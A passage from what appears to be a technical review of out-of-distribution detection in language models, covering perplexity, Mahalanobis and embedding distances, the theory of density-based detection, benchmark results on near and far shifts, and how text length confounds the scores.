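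Embeddings have typical sets too. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how far the 1,024-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 harmless texts lay from their mean. The distances closely followed the distribution expected of a Gaussian, with 90% of the texts in a thin shell around the mean and hardly any near it. A text at the mean would be atypical, yet have the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance.

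Zhang and colleagues object that the boundary of the typical set is arbitrary. If we replace one arrangement of 75 ones and 25 zeros in the set with the sequence of 100 ones, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable. They think estimation error better explains the image results, since the true source of CIFAR-10 would presumably never produce a house number.

A very small error in a model's probabilities can make foreign texts score as more normal than genuine ones. Suppose a source produces a million texts with equal probability, and a model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to 10,000 foreign texts, which the source never produces. Each foreign text then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each genuine text. The model still predicts genuine texts almost perfectly, since their average surprisal rises by only 0.01 nats.

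This explanation assumes that the source could never produce the foreign input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt this even for images, because adding the slightest random noise to either collection would make every image possible under both. The assumption clearly fails for the Eiffel Tower report, since a news agency would publish that report if the tower collapsed.

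### How density depends on representation

Le Lan and Dinh argue that likelihood could be a misleading sign of anomalies even if a model estimated it perfectly. A probability density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when we stretch the scale. Suppose a measurement falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.8 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.2, evenly within each interval. The densities are 0.8 and 0.2, so values in the upper interval look anomalous. If we stretch the lower interval to eight times its length and leave the upper one as it is, the density in the lower interval falls to 0.1. Now the lower interval looks anomalous, although the objects we measured have not changed.

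For any smooth, invertible change of representation z = f(x), the new density is

p(z) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of f's derivatives and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can produce practically any ranking of the inputs. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A perfect density model therefore identifies anomalies only if there is a reason to think that the representation suits the task.

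The argument applies directly to Gaussians fitted to hidden states. Mahalanobis distance does not change if we rotate or rescale the embeddings, because the covariance matrix changes with them. But the layers of a language model transform hidden states nonlinearly, and no theorem identifies a layer at which low density means that the input is unfamiliar.

Perplexity is less exposed to arbitrary rescaling, because the probability of a discrete text does not depend on units. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not carry over directly to discrete data, but they point to tokenization as a similarly arbitrary choice. Suppose texts A and B each have 20 tokens, with total surprisals of 60 and 66 nats. B looks stranger, because it averages 3.3 nats per token to A's 3.0. If another tokenizer splits B's unusual names into more pieces, giving B 25 tokens with the same total surprisal and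 leaving A unchanged, B's average falls to 2.64 and A looks stranger.

One reply is to divide by a background density. In the measurement example, suppose the background has a density of 0.5 in both intervals, so the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. Stretching the lower interval reduces its background density to 0.0625, but its ratio is still 0.1/0.0625 = 1.6. This invariance is a theoretical reason to prefer relative scores such as the likelihood ratio. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the ratio as a principled method rather than a fix. Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios promising but note that they require an explicit guess about what anomalies look like.

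Another explanation is the design of the networks, whose inductive biases favour some patterns over others. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied normalizing flows, the family of networks that includes Glow. They found that these networks learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are common to many kinds of images, instead of features specific to the training images. According to Zhang and colleagues, changing the architecture improved detection but made the likelihoods worse, so the design that predicts best may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar input. In a language model, the counterpart of these pixel correlations might be grammar and stock phrases, which a report on an unprecedented event shares with other reports.

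### Learning from reference texts alone

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score computed from one input at a time can detect every kind of unfamiliar text. For any such score, some unfamiliar sources produce text that it detects no better than chance, even if it uses the true reference distribution.

The proof relies on a score reducing each text to a single number. Suppose a thousand reports are equally probable under the reference source, and a faulty news feed sends the same one whenever it should have sent any of the thousand. The feed is now a different source, but the probabilities of its texts under the reference source are distributed exactly as before, so an AUROC based on them is 0.5. Someone who compared many texts would notice the repetition, but a detector that scores each text separately cannot. Similar counterexamples can be constructed for other scores.

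Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, study when a detector can learn its task from reference data alone. They call detection learnable if some training method comes arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class as the reference data grow, at a rate guaranteed for every pair of reference and OOD sources under consideration. They prove that OOD detection, unlike ordinary classification, cannot have such a guarantee without restrictions on the sources.

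Detection is hard to learn when the reference and OOD sources can produce the same text. The best decision then depends on how often the OOD source produces that text, and the reference data contain no information about this. When the sources don't overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of exactly 500 tokens meet this condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²³⁰⁰ of them, so the guarantee has little practical value.

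In the more realistic case where the number of reference sources is limited, detection is learnable if and only if, for each reference source, a single detector can be nearly optimal on that source and on every OOD source that might occur. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm. Their most favourable case is a far shift, where OOD images differ clearly from the reference images in both content and style. The report on the Eiffel Tower is at the other extreme, because it has the same style as the reference text and could come from the same source.

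### The "wrong questions" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most scores do not estimate the quantity a user needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution)

Perplexity at best estimates the denominator, the density of the reference data, and a better model of that data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with reference data from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the exact reference density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags large negative values, which are almost never OOD. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives 0.92, the highest AUROC possible for these two distributions.

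They found a related problem with distances when they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had never required the classifier to tell dogs from cats. In larger image models, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required OOD examples, and directions chosen for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

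Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Scores based on the model's uncertainty about its answer missed more than 90% of the inputs from two other datasets. This result is weaker evidence against perplexity and embedding distance, because neither measures uncertainty about a label.

The objection is most convincing for classifiers, which can discard anything their labels do not require. A language model must predict every token, so its hidden states probably retain more of what distinguishes unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues agree that training on broad data generally improves detection, but in the largest image model they tested, familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped so much that any distance score would have an error above 5%.

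For perplexity, the best answer is to estimate the missing numerator, p(x | OOD), with a background model and compute a likelihood ratio, but the ratio is only as good as the background model. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice. Likewise, a background model trained on web pages may represent recipes and chat logs well, but it gives little idea of how probable a report of an unprecedented event should be, because each such event is different.

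### What counts as in-distribution

These results all depend on a reference distribution, which is hard to identify for a general-purpose model. Developers usually train such a model first on much of the web, then on selected documents and example conversations. Many then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of training it to imitate a fixed collection of texts. The finished model's probabilities therefore do not estimate the distribution of any one of these sources. Developers often do not disclose the training data or the proportions in which they mixed it, so outsiders cannot check whether it included texts similar to a given input.

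Broad training data also weakens perplexity as a signal. Suppose a model has learned a mixture of sources exactly, with source q making up a share w. The probability p(x) it gives a text x is then at least w · q(x), so a text from q has at most log(1/w) nats more surprisal than it would under a perfect model of q alone. If q makes up one part in a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats for the whole text, or 0.014 nats per token in a 500-token report. The divergence per token is therefore close to zero even for rare sources, and differences in perplexity between sources come almost entirely from entropy. Real models learn the mixture imperfectly, so their divergences are larger, but a genre can be rare in the training data and still easy to predict.

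Saghir avoids the problem by defining OOD texts as those that differ from the reference texts chosen for a particular use, whether or not the model's training data contained similar texts. Under this definition, a toxic message is OOD for a detector that uses non-toxic messages as its reference, even though toxic messages are common on the web.

The training cutoff marks a date, but it does not define a distribution either. A report on an event after the cutoff cannot be in the training data, and neither can that day's weather forecast or football results. Yet the forecast and results may be almost indistinguishable in form from thousands of texts that are in the data.

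## Benchmark experiments on near and far shifts

A general-purpose model has no clear reference distribution, but experimenters can create one. In most benchmarks, they treat one collection of texts as normal, often fine-tune a model on it, and check whether texts from other collections get higher scores.

### News from other publishers

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with embedding distances in text-generating models, which few earlier studies of OOD detection had covered. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on BBC articles and tested it on five other collections. Two contain news articles, one set from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and the other from 38 major publishers. The other three contain Reddit stories, forum conversations and chat dialogues. The table gives the AUROC of three scores. Relative Mahalanobis distance has an advantage over the other two because it also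 uses 10,000 web pages as background data.

| Test texts | Output perplexity | Input Mahalanobis distance | Input relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| 38 other publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Both distances separated chats from BBC articles almost perfectly. When a BBC article was paired with an unfamiliar one from CNN or the *Daily Mail*, the unfamiliar article had the higher Mahalanobis distance in only 65% of pairs and usually had the lower output perplexity. Ren and colleagues also averaged perplexity over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, but this took ten times as long and raised perplexity's AUROC only to 0.497.

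Input Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting collections that shared less wording with the BBC articles. The average overlap with the reference articles, measured on sequences of one to four words, was 7.3% for new BBC articles, 6.2% for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 5.3% for the other publishers, 2.8% for Reddit, 2.7% for the forums and 1.2% for the chats. The AUROCs for the five collections other than the BBC rose in the same order. Five collections are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the distance mostly reflects vocabulary and phrasing.

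A "near" shift here means a change of publisher, which brings many other changes with it. The *Daily Mail* articles that Ren and colleagues print contain leftovers from the web page, such as "Scroll down for video" and picture captions that repeat the story. They also removed one sentence at a time from an article containing tweets and recomputed its score. The tweets raised the score, while the main text lowered it.

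The "unfamiliar" reports probably describe events no more recent than the familiar ones, since the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection dates from 2015 and the BBC collection from 2018. A score could perform perfectly on this test even if the events in the reports had no effect on it.

Distances computed on the summaries did better on the same near shift, with an AUROC of 0.944 for output Mahalanobis distance and 0.651 for input Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, which repeat text or miss the subject, look very different from the human-written summaries used as the reference. If so, output distance mainly detects that the summarizer has failed, and it could miss a report of an unprecedented event written in ordinary prose that the summarizer handles well.

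### Legal text in the translation test

Ren and colleagues made the same comparison with an English-to-French translation model, which works on single sentences. On six of the nine test collections, the perplexity of the translations tended to be lower for unfamiliar input than for familiar input. Relative Mahalanobis distance on the input scored between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of the nine.

The exception was a collection of legal texts, which no score detected much better than chance. The highest AUROC was 0.511, from input Mahalanobis distance. Relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389, meaning it tended to rate legal text as more familiar than in-domain text. Its AUROC fell to 0.269 when the background sentences came from C4 instead of a translation corpus.

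Word overlap may again explain this result. In a sample of each collection, 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for new sentences from the training source. The model also translated legal text well. The benchmark labels the legal sentences OOD because they come from a different source, but they were hardly unfamiliar to this model. Missing them is a failure only if the detector is meant to identify the source.

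### The 2026 rerun

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with 100,000 reference articles instead of 10,000. They left out the forum conversations, a dataset that has since been retracted. They compared AP-OOD, their method with learned token weights, against older scores. The table groups the methods by whether they use outside examples, which here are web pages from C4.

| Score | Outside examples | CNN and *Daily Mail*: AUROC | FPR95 | Chat dialogues: AUROC | FPR95 |
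|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | None | 0.417 | 77.8% | 0.779 | 47.4% |
| Input nearest neighbour | None | 0.543 | 99.4% | 0.988 | 3.1% |
| Input Mahalanobis | None | 0.690 | 92.2% | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| Input AP-OOD | Only to choose settings | 0.975 | 12.9% | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Input relative Mahalanobis | 10,000 | 0.814 | 62.6% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Input classifier | 10,000 | 0.995 | 1.8% | 1.000 | 0.0% |
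| Input AP-OOD, trained with outside examples | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.0% |

All the distance methods do well on the chats, so the chats barely distinguish them. On the near shift, Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of the articles at the usual threshold. Output perplexity missed fewer, 78%, even though its AUROC was far lower. A minority of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries must have had higher perplexity than nearly all the BBC summaries, while most of the others had unusually low perplexity. A detector with a strict threshold can catch that minority, but AUROC takes all the summaries into account, so the low-perplexity ones reduce it.

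Hofmann and colleagues trained the version of AP-OOD behind the 0.975 result only on BBC articles, but they chose its settings by checking which ones best detected C4 pages. One setting, β, controls how unevenly the method weights tokens. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, FPR95 was 11% with β at 0.25, 39% with β at 1 and 63% with β at 2. On Reddit stories, it stayed below 0.2% for all three values. The choice of settings therefore matters more when the shift is small, and someone without suitable outside texts would have to guess which settings to use.

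Hofmann and colleagues also looked at which tokens AP-OOD weighted most heavily in four generated summaries. They found it hard to trace a high score to a single token or a small group of tokens. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that the method responds to features spread through a text, such as a publisher's house style. It provides no evidence that one surprising word, such as "collapsed" in the report on the Eiffel Tower, would be enough to produce a high score.

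### What outside examples add

When trained with outside examples, even a simple classifier detected the near shift almost perfectly. It learned to distinguish BBC articles from web pages, and articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* evidently fell on the web side of the boundary. But Ren and colleagues found that the classifier gave news from other publishers much the same scores as Reddit stories and chats. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed this news between the BBC articles and the Reddit stories and chats, so it is more informative about how far a text has shifted.

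Relative distance also needs more outside text. Hofmann and colleagues could not compute it with fewer than 1,024 outside examples, whereas the classifier can learn from a handful. On the far shifts, every method they tested except relative distance achieved near-perfect detection with just eight outside examples.

In the translation test, Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD with 100,000 outside sentences. Its average FPR95 on the input improved from 75% to 49%, but on legal text it worsened from 89% to 96%. General web text is a poor guide to how legal sentences differ from the training data, and they may not differ at all.

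### Perplexity on a broadly trained model

The summarizer and the translator each had a narrow set of reference texts. For Pythia-160M, Hofmann and colleagues used the model's training data as the reference and scored the inputs without fine-tuning the model. That data is the Pile, a large and deliberately varied collection of text.

| Test texts | Perplexity: AUROC | FPR95 | Mahalanobis: AUROC | FPR95 | AP-OOD: AUROC | FPR95 |
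|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 72.7% | 0.353 | 92.9% | 0.880 | 88.3% |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 86.9% | 0.547 | 87.8% | 0.681 | 91.5% |
| Articles on long Covid | 0.895 | 68.6% | 0.755 | 98.1% | 0.918 | 40.3% |
| Hospital notes | 0.859 | 65.2% | 0.757 | 90.8% | 0.864 | 57.4% |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 2.9% | 0.979 | 10.9% | 0.991 | 1.5% |
| **Mean** | **0.776** | **59.3%** | **0.678** | **76.1%** | **0.867** | **55.8%** |

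Here perplexity beat Mahalanobis distance on average and on four of the five collections. One likely reason is that the Pile, unlike the set of BBC articles, contains many unrelated kinds of text, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. Perplexity does not need a Gaussian, and Pythia was trained to lower its surprisal on the Pile. The experiment also switched from output to input perplexity, so the reference text's breadth may explain only part of the reversal.

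Perplexity did no better than chance on the annual reports, with an AUROC of 0.483. Companies reuse much of the wording of such reports from year to year, so low entropy may have hidden any mismatch.

The articles on long Covid come closest to testing new events, but they also contain medical vocabulary. On the hospital notes, which were written before the disease existed, perplexity had almost the same AUROC (0.859) and a slightly better FPR95, so medical writing can produce a result like this without any new event.

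The comparison is only a rough control. Hospital notes may score high because they are full of abbreviations, while articles on long Covid read more like the published research in the Pile. New terms such as "SARS-CoV-2" probably raised the articles' surprisal too, at least the first time each term appeared. Separating genre from topic would require articles from the same journals about an older illness, such as chronic fatigue syndrome. If those scored nearly as high, the new disease would have contributed little to the long Covid articles' scores.

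The FPR95 of 68.6% also reflects the variety of the Pile. The threshold has to accept 95% of the Pile's texts, including many that are hard to predict, so it is set at a high perplexity. An article on long Covid can be harder to predict than most of the Pile and still fall below the threshold.

### Genre, topic and small edits

A change of topic within one genre resembles a new event more than a change of publisher does. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues compared input perplexity under a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the confidence of a classifier trained on the reference texts' labels, treating low confidence as a sign of novelty.

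When only the genre or source changed, perplexity outperformed confidence on eleven of twelve pairs of datasets. With short film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews of businesses as the test, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence. Confidence did better when the test texts belonged to unseen classes. On HuffPost articles from unseen news categories, its AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.602 for perplexity. On Wikipedia entries about unseen types of subject, confidence reached 0.888 and perplexity 0.754.

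Arora and colleagues then varied the size of each shift. Perplexity responded strongly when they appended longer passages of unrelated text to film reviews. Confidence responded more when they moved additional news categories out of the reference set. A classifier learns from labels which differences matter, but a report on an unprecedented event usually comes with no labels.

Other classifier-based scores can do worse than chance when the genre changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reported this for several existing scores, also using short film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews as the test. Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the reviewer's opinion, which probably made the classifier more confident on them than on the film reviews. The paper's own score, based on how smoothly the model transforms hidden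 states between layers, did best on this shift but poorly on unseen classes.

The smallest shifts in these benchmarks come from editing reference texts. Arora and colleagues tested film reviews that people had changed just enough to reverse the verdict. They also tested several automatic changes to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The last column shows results for a classifier trained on word counts from both the original and the edited texts.

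| Edited texts | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the verdict reversed | 0.535 | 0.775 |
| Sentence pairs with one misspelled word | 0.439 | 0.984 |
| Sentence pairs with "and false is not true" appended | 0.445 | 0.999 |
| Sentence pairs with "and true is true" appended five times | 0.196 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.973 |

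The rewritten reviews are the closest available match to the Eiffel Tower report, because a few ordinary words change what the text claims. Perplexity performed close to chance on them, and even the classifier trained on both versions reached only 0.775.

The antonym pairs show how repetition can reverse the ranking. The second sentence in each pair repeats most of the first, so the model predicts it easily, and the one changed word adds too little surprisal to offset this. News reports are also repetitive, so the same effect could lower their perplexity.

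The result for the misspelled word is more puzzling, because Haller and colleagues found that typos raise perplexity. But they compared edited statements with the originals, whereas AUROC compares each edited text with every normal one. A typo can raise a sentence's perplexity without raising it above that of other sentences that were already harder to predict. This explains an AUROC near 0.5, but the measured value was below 0.5, which suggests that the edited pairs also differed from the normal ones in some other way.

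### Far shifts and claims of near perfection

The subtitle of *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal and colleagues, 2023) calls pretrained language models "near perfect" for detecting text from another domain. The claim is based on far shifts. One test used posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as the reference and three other text collections as the OOD inputs. Distances between embeddings from RoBERTa without fine-tuning had AUROCs between 0.990 and 1.000.

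The result depends on the reference texts. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the method with short film reviews as the reference, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.971 and missed 15% of the unfamiliar texts, while cosine distance reached 0.919 and missed 41%. With LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, both distances reached AUROCs of about 0.99 on the same test and missed almost none of the unfamiliar texts.

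Liu and colleagues also tested near shifts, using requests to a digital assistant about banking or travel. They treated half the request types in each domain as the reference and the other half as OOD. A transfer request might be in the reference half and a question about an account balance in the OOD half. The table gives the results for cosine distance.

| LLaMA model | Banking: AUROC | FPR95 | Travel: AUROC | FPR95 |
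|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.887 | 73.8% |
| 13B | 0.903 | 51.4% | 0.922 | 73.0% |
| 30B | 0.910 | 42.4% | 0.928 | 52.3% |
| 65B | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 7.6% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 14.7% | 0.978 | 4.9% |

All four model sizes were near perfect on far shifts, but only the largest did well on near shifts without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar request types made it slightly better than the largest one. This trained the model to name the type of each request, and the embeddings of requests of the same type moved closer together. The fine-tuned model still made some mistakes. For instance, it could take "what is the balance on my bills" for a question about a bank balance.

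The kind of fine-tuning also affects how well embedding distance detects unfamiliar text. Uppaal and colleagues found that training RoBERTa longer as a classifier made detection worse. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem when they added a classifier to LLaMA, but it largely disappeared when they trained the model to write the name of the class instead.

Liu and colleagues did not test the perplexity of the input. Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to it in 2025, using 20 Newsgroups with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Scoring texts by their total probability gave an AUROC of only 0.008 when the OOD inputs were short film reviews. But total probability depends heavily on length, so this result mostly reflects the film reviews being shorter than the newsgroup posts and is weak evidence about perplexity. Zhang and colleagues also scored texts by the likelihood ratio between base and fine-tuned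 models, which gave AUROCs between 0.995 and 1.000 on all three far shifts. They note that an earlier study found the ratio inferior to another method on smaller models, and they attribute their better result to scale.

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use models released in 2023 or earlier. Today's leading models are far larger, and the trend across LLaMA sizes suggests that their embeddings would separate similar requests better. The trend may not extend to news of unprecedented events, because the difference between a request about bills and one about a bank balance, unlike such events, appears many times in the training data.

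### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because some tests score outputs and others score inputs. *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) compared scores based on output probabilities with Mahalanobis distance in translation, summarization and question answering. When models trained to translate English into German were given French sentences, most scores that combined the probabilities of several models did worse than chance. The models were overconfident on text they could not translate properly. Something similar happened when a question-answering model trained mostly on English received questions in Russian. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that it fell back on producing common tokens.

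Mahalanobis distance on the input did much better in both cases, and it detected sentences with scrambled word order almost perfectly. But for a model trained to translate English into Russian, it did slightly worse than other scores on French sentences and Reddit comments.

How well perplexity detects unfamiliar input also depends on the breadth of the reference texts. Arora and colleagues tested it on two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. The AUROC was 0.967 with SNLI as the reference and MNLI as the OOD input, but 0.757 with the roles swapped. SNLI consists of simple descriptions of everyday scenes, whereas MNLI covers many genres, so a model trained on MNLI can predict SNLI text fairly well. A general-purpose model resembles the model trained on MNLI, but its training text is far larger and more varied.

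Some differences between studies have no clear explanation. Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.944 for output Mahalanobis distance on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, while Hofmann and colleagues got 0.627 with the same kind of model and the same datasets. Ren and colleagues computed the reference embeddings from summaries written by people. Hofmann and colleagues describe using summaries generated by the model, which may account for part of the gap.

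The two studies' results differ even more on translation. For sentences about information technology, output perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 in the first study and 0.913 in the second. The first study's translation model was trained for 2 million steps, and the second's for 100,000. One guess is that the longer training made the first model confident on unfamiliar sentences too. The gap in AUROC between the studies is wider than most gaps between methods within either study, so a ranking of methods on one trained model is weak evidence of how they will perform on another.

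## Checks for text length and other confounds

Two collections of text that differ in source or topic usually differ in other ways too. If one has longer texts, a detector can separate them by length alone, and its AUROC will look like evidence that it detects unfamiliar text. Length is then a confound, a factor that differs between the two groups and also affects the score. Dates can also be a confound in texts about later events.

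### How length affects the scores

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, even though perplexity is averaged over tokens. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, scored human-written passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews with GPT-2. Surprisal averaged 3.46 nats per token in 200-token passages and 5.48 in 10-token ones, or perplexities of 32 and 240. This is probably because the first few tokens of any text have little context to predict them from. The short passages also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.37 nats compared with 0.42. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports the same pattern for well-written sentences, whose perplexities fell as length increased and varied very widely below 25 tokens.

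A single threshold does not work for all lengths. If the scores at each length follow a bell curve, as they roughly do here, a threshold of 4.15 nats flags 5% of the 200-token passages but about 83% of the 10-token ones. Janga and Zhan set a separate threshold for each length, which kept the average false-alarm rate within 0.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. They wanted to detect AI-written text rather than unfamiliar text, but their method would work for both.

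Embeddings also depend on length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured how similar their embeddings were. With DeBERTa-v3, which is not trained to compare sentences, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. Of two models that are trained to compare sentences, BGE showed a rise from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments were also closer to the average direction of all comments, so measuring novelty by cosine distance from that average would make short comments look more novel.

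*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the apparent effects of text length to how a model combines token vectors and to changes of meaning within a text, which longer texts have more room for. Length itself may not be the underlying cause, but a benchmark whose texts differ in length is still hard to interpret.

Liu and Shu also describe an easy check. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed differences in topic, author and date. The random comments still produced 81% of the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users that an earlier analysis had found in the raw similarities. A novelty benchmark could be checked the same way, with each OOD text replaced by a normal text of the same length. If AUROC stays high, the detector is separating the texts by length.

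An even simpler baseline is to use length as the score. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) included answer length when testing how well uncertainty scores predict wrong answers. Length was competitive with purpose-built scores when answers were graded by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when another language model graded them. The word-overlap and embedding-similarity grades themselves depended on answer length. Santilli and colleagues prove that AUROC is systematically biased when the same factor influences both the score and errors in the labels.

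### Matching texts by length

Saghir tested how much of several scores' performance remained when the normal and OOD texts had similar lengths. The tests used four collections, whose OOD texts were toxic chatbot conversations, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules), hateful tweets and spam text messages. For each collection, 200 to 250 normal texts served as the reference. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters.

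Saghir's own score is a Mahalanobis distance computed on nine features that summarize how a text's hidden states change from layer to layer. Two of these features compare the two main parts of each layer: attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

| What the features describe | Features |
|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states in successive layers | Average cosine similarity; lowest cosine similarity; average change of direction in the last third of the layers; ratio of that change to the change in the first third |
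| Variation of hidden states across the text's tokens | Trend from layer to layer; standard deviation across layers |
| Attention and MLP outputs | Average cosine similarity between them; change in attention's share of their combined size from the first third of the layers to the last |
| One early layer | Cosine similarity to the next layer, one sixth of the way through the model |

Saghir started with 21 candidate features and removed them one at a time to find the set that best separated the groups in the development data. A set could score well in this search even if it ranked the groups backward, giving anomalous text the smaller distances. In the results below, a larger distance always means more anomalous, so a backward ranking does not count as good separation.

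To match lengths, Saghir sorted the texts into up to ten bins by token count and kept equal numbers of normal and OOD texts in each bin. The AUROC is an average over five random selections. Before matching, the average OOD text was 2.3 times as long as the average normal one for toxic chats and spam, and 3.3 times as long for jailbreaks. After matching, the averages were within 5% of each other. Hateful and ordinary tweets had about the same average length even before matching.

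The table compares the nine-feature distance with two scores that Saghir adapted from work on generated answers. Input-D²H combines how widely a text's hidden states spread around their average with how far they drift between layers. Input-TV is a version of Wang and colleagues' trajectory score, which is the average change in distance from one layer to the next.

| OOD texts | Input-D²H: all texts | Matched | Input-TV: all texts | Matched | Nine features: all texts | Matched |
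|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.311 | 0.411 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.395 | 0.415 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Input-D²H had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but matching the texts by length reduced it to 0.530, barely better than chance. Its AUROC fell little on the tweets, where the average lengths were already similar. Matching raised Input-TV's AUROC on spam from 0.528 to 0.805, so a difference in length can also hide a useful signal.

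Matching changes which texts the test includes. For the nine-feature distance, it kept only 30% of the messages in the spam test, leaving 59 in each group. The matched result applies only to lengths at which both spam and ordinary messages occur, and some of the changes in AUROC may come from this selection.

### Why distances can rank texts backward

Length does not explain the results on hateful tweets, because matching texts by length barely changed them. The nine-feature distance still ranked hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones. On new tweets that Saghir had held back, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, while a simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features and tweets. The features therefore contained useful information, but distance from the reference centre was a poor way to use it. Results on toxic chats were similar, with 0.656 for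 the classifier and 0.457 for the distance.

The explanation begins with the identity introduced earlier, which splits a group's mean squared distance into displacement (the squared distance from its centre to the reference centre) and spread around its own centre. For a group with centre ν and covariance C, and a reference centre μ, it is

E[d²] = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(P C)

P is the inverse of the reference covariance, apart from a small stabilising constant, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The identity follows from writing z − μ as (z − ν) + (ν − μ), expanding the square and averaging over the group. The cross term disappears because deviations from a group's own centre average to zero.

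With nine features, normal texts have a spread of about 9. Suppose a foreign group has a clearly different centre but is much more uniform:

| | Displacement | Spread | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal texts | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Foreign texts | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The foreign texts lie closer to the reference centre on average, even though their own centre lies further away. Saghir found this pattern in the real data. The next table gives the differences between the OOD and normal groups on length-matched held-out texts. The last row comes from Civil Comments, a separate collection of online comments.

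| OOD texts | Difference in displacement | Difference in spread | AUROC | AUROC with spread equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chats | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 | 0.636 |
| Toxic comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 | 0.488 |

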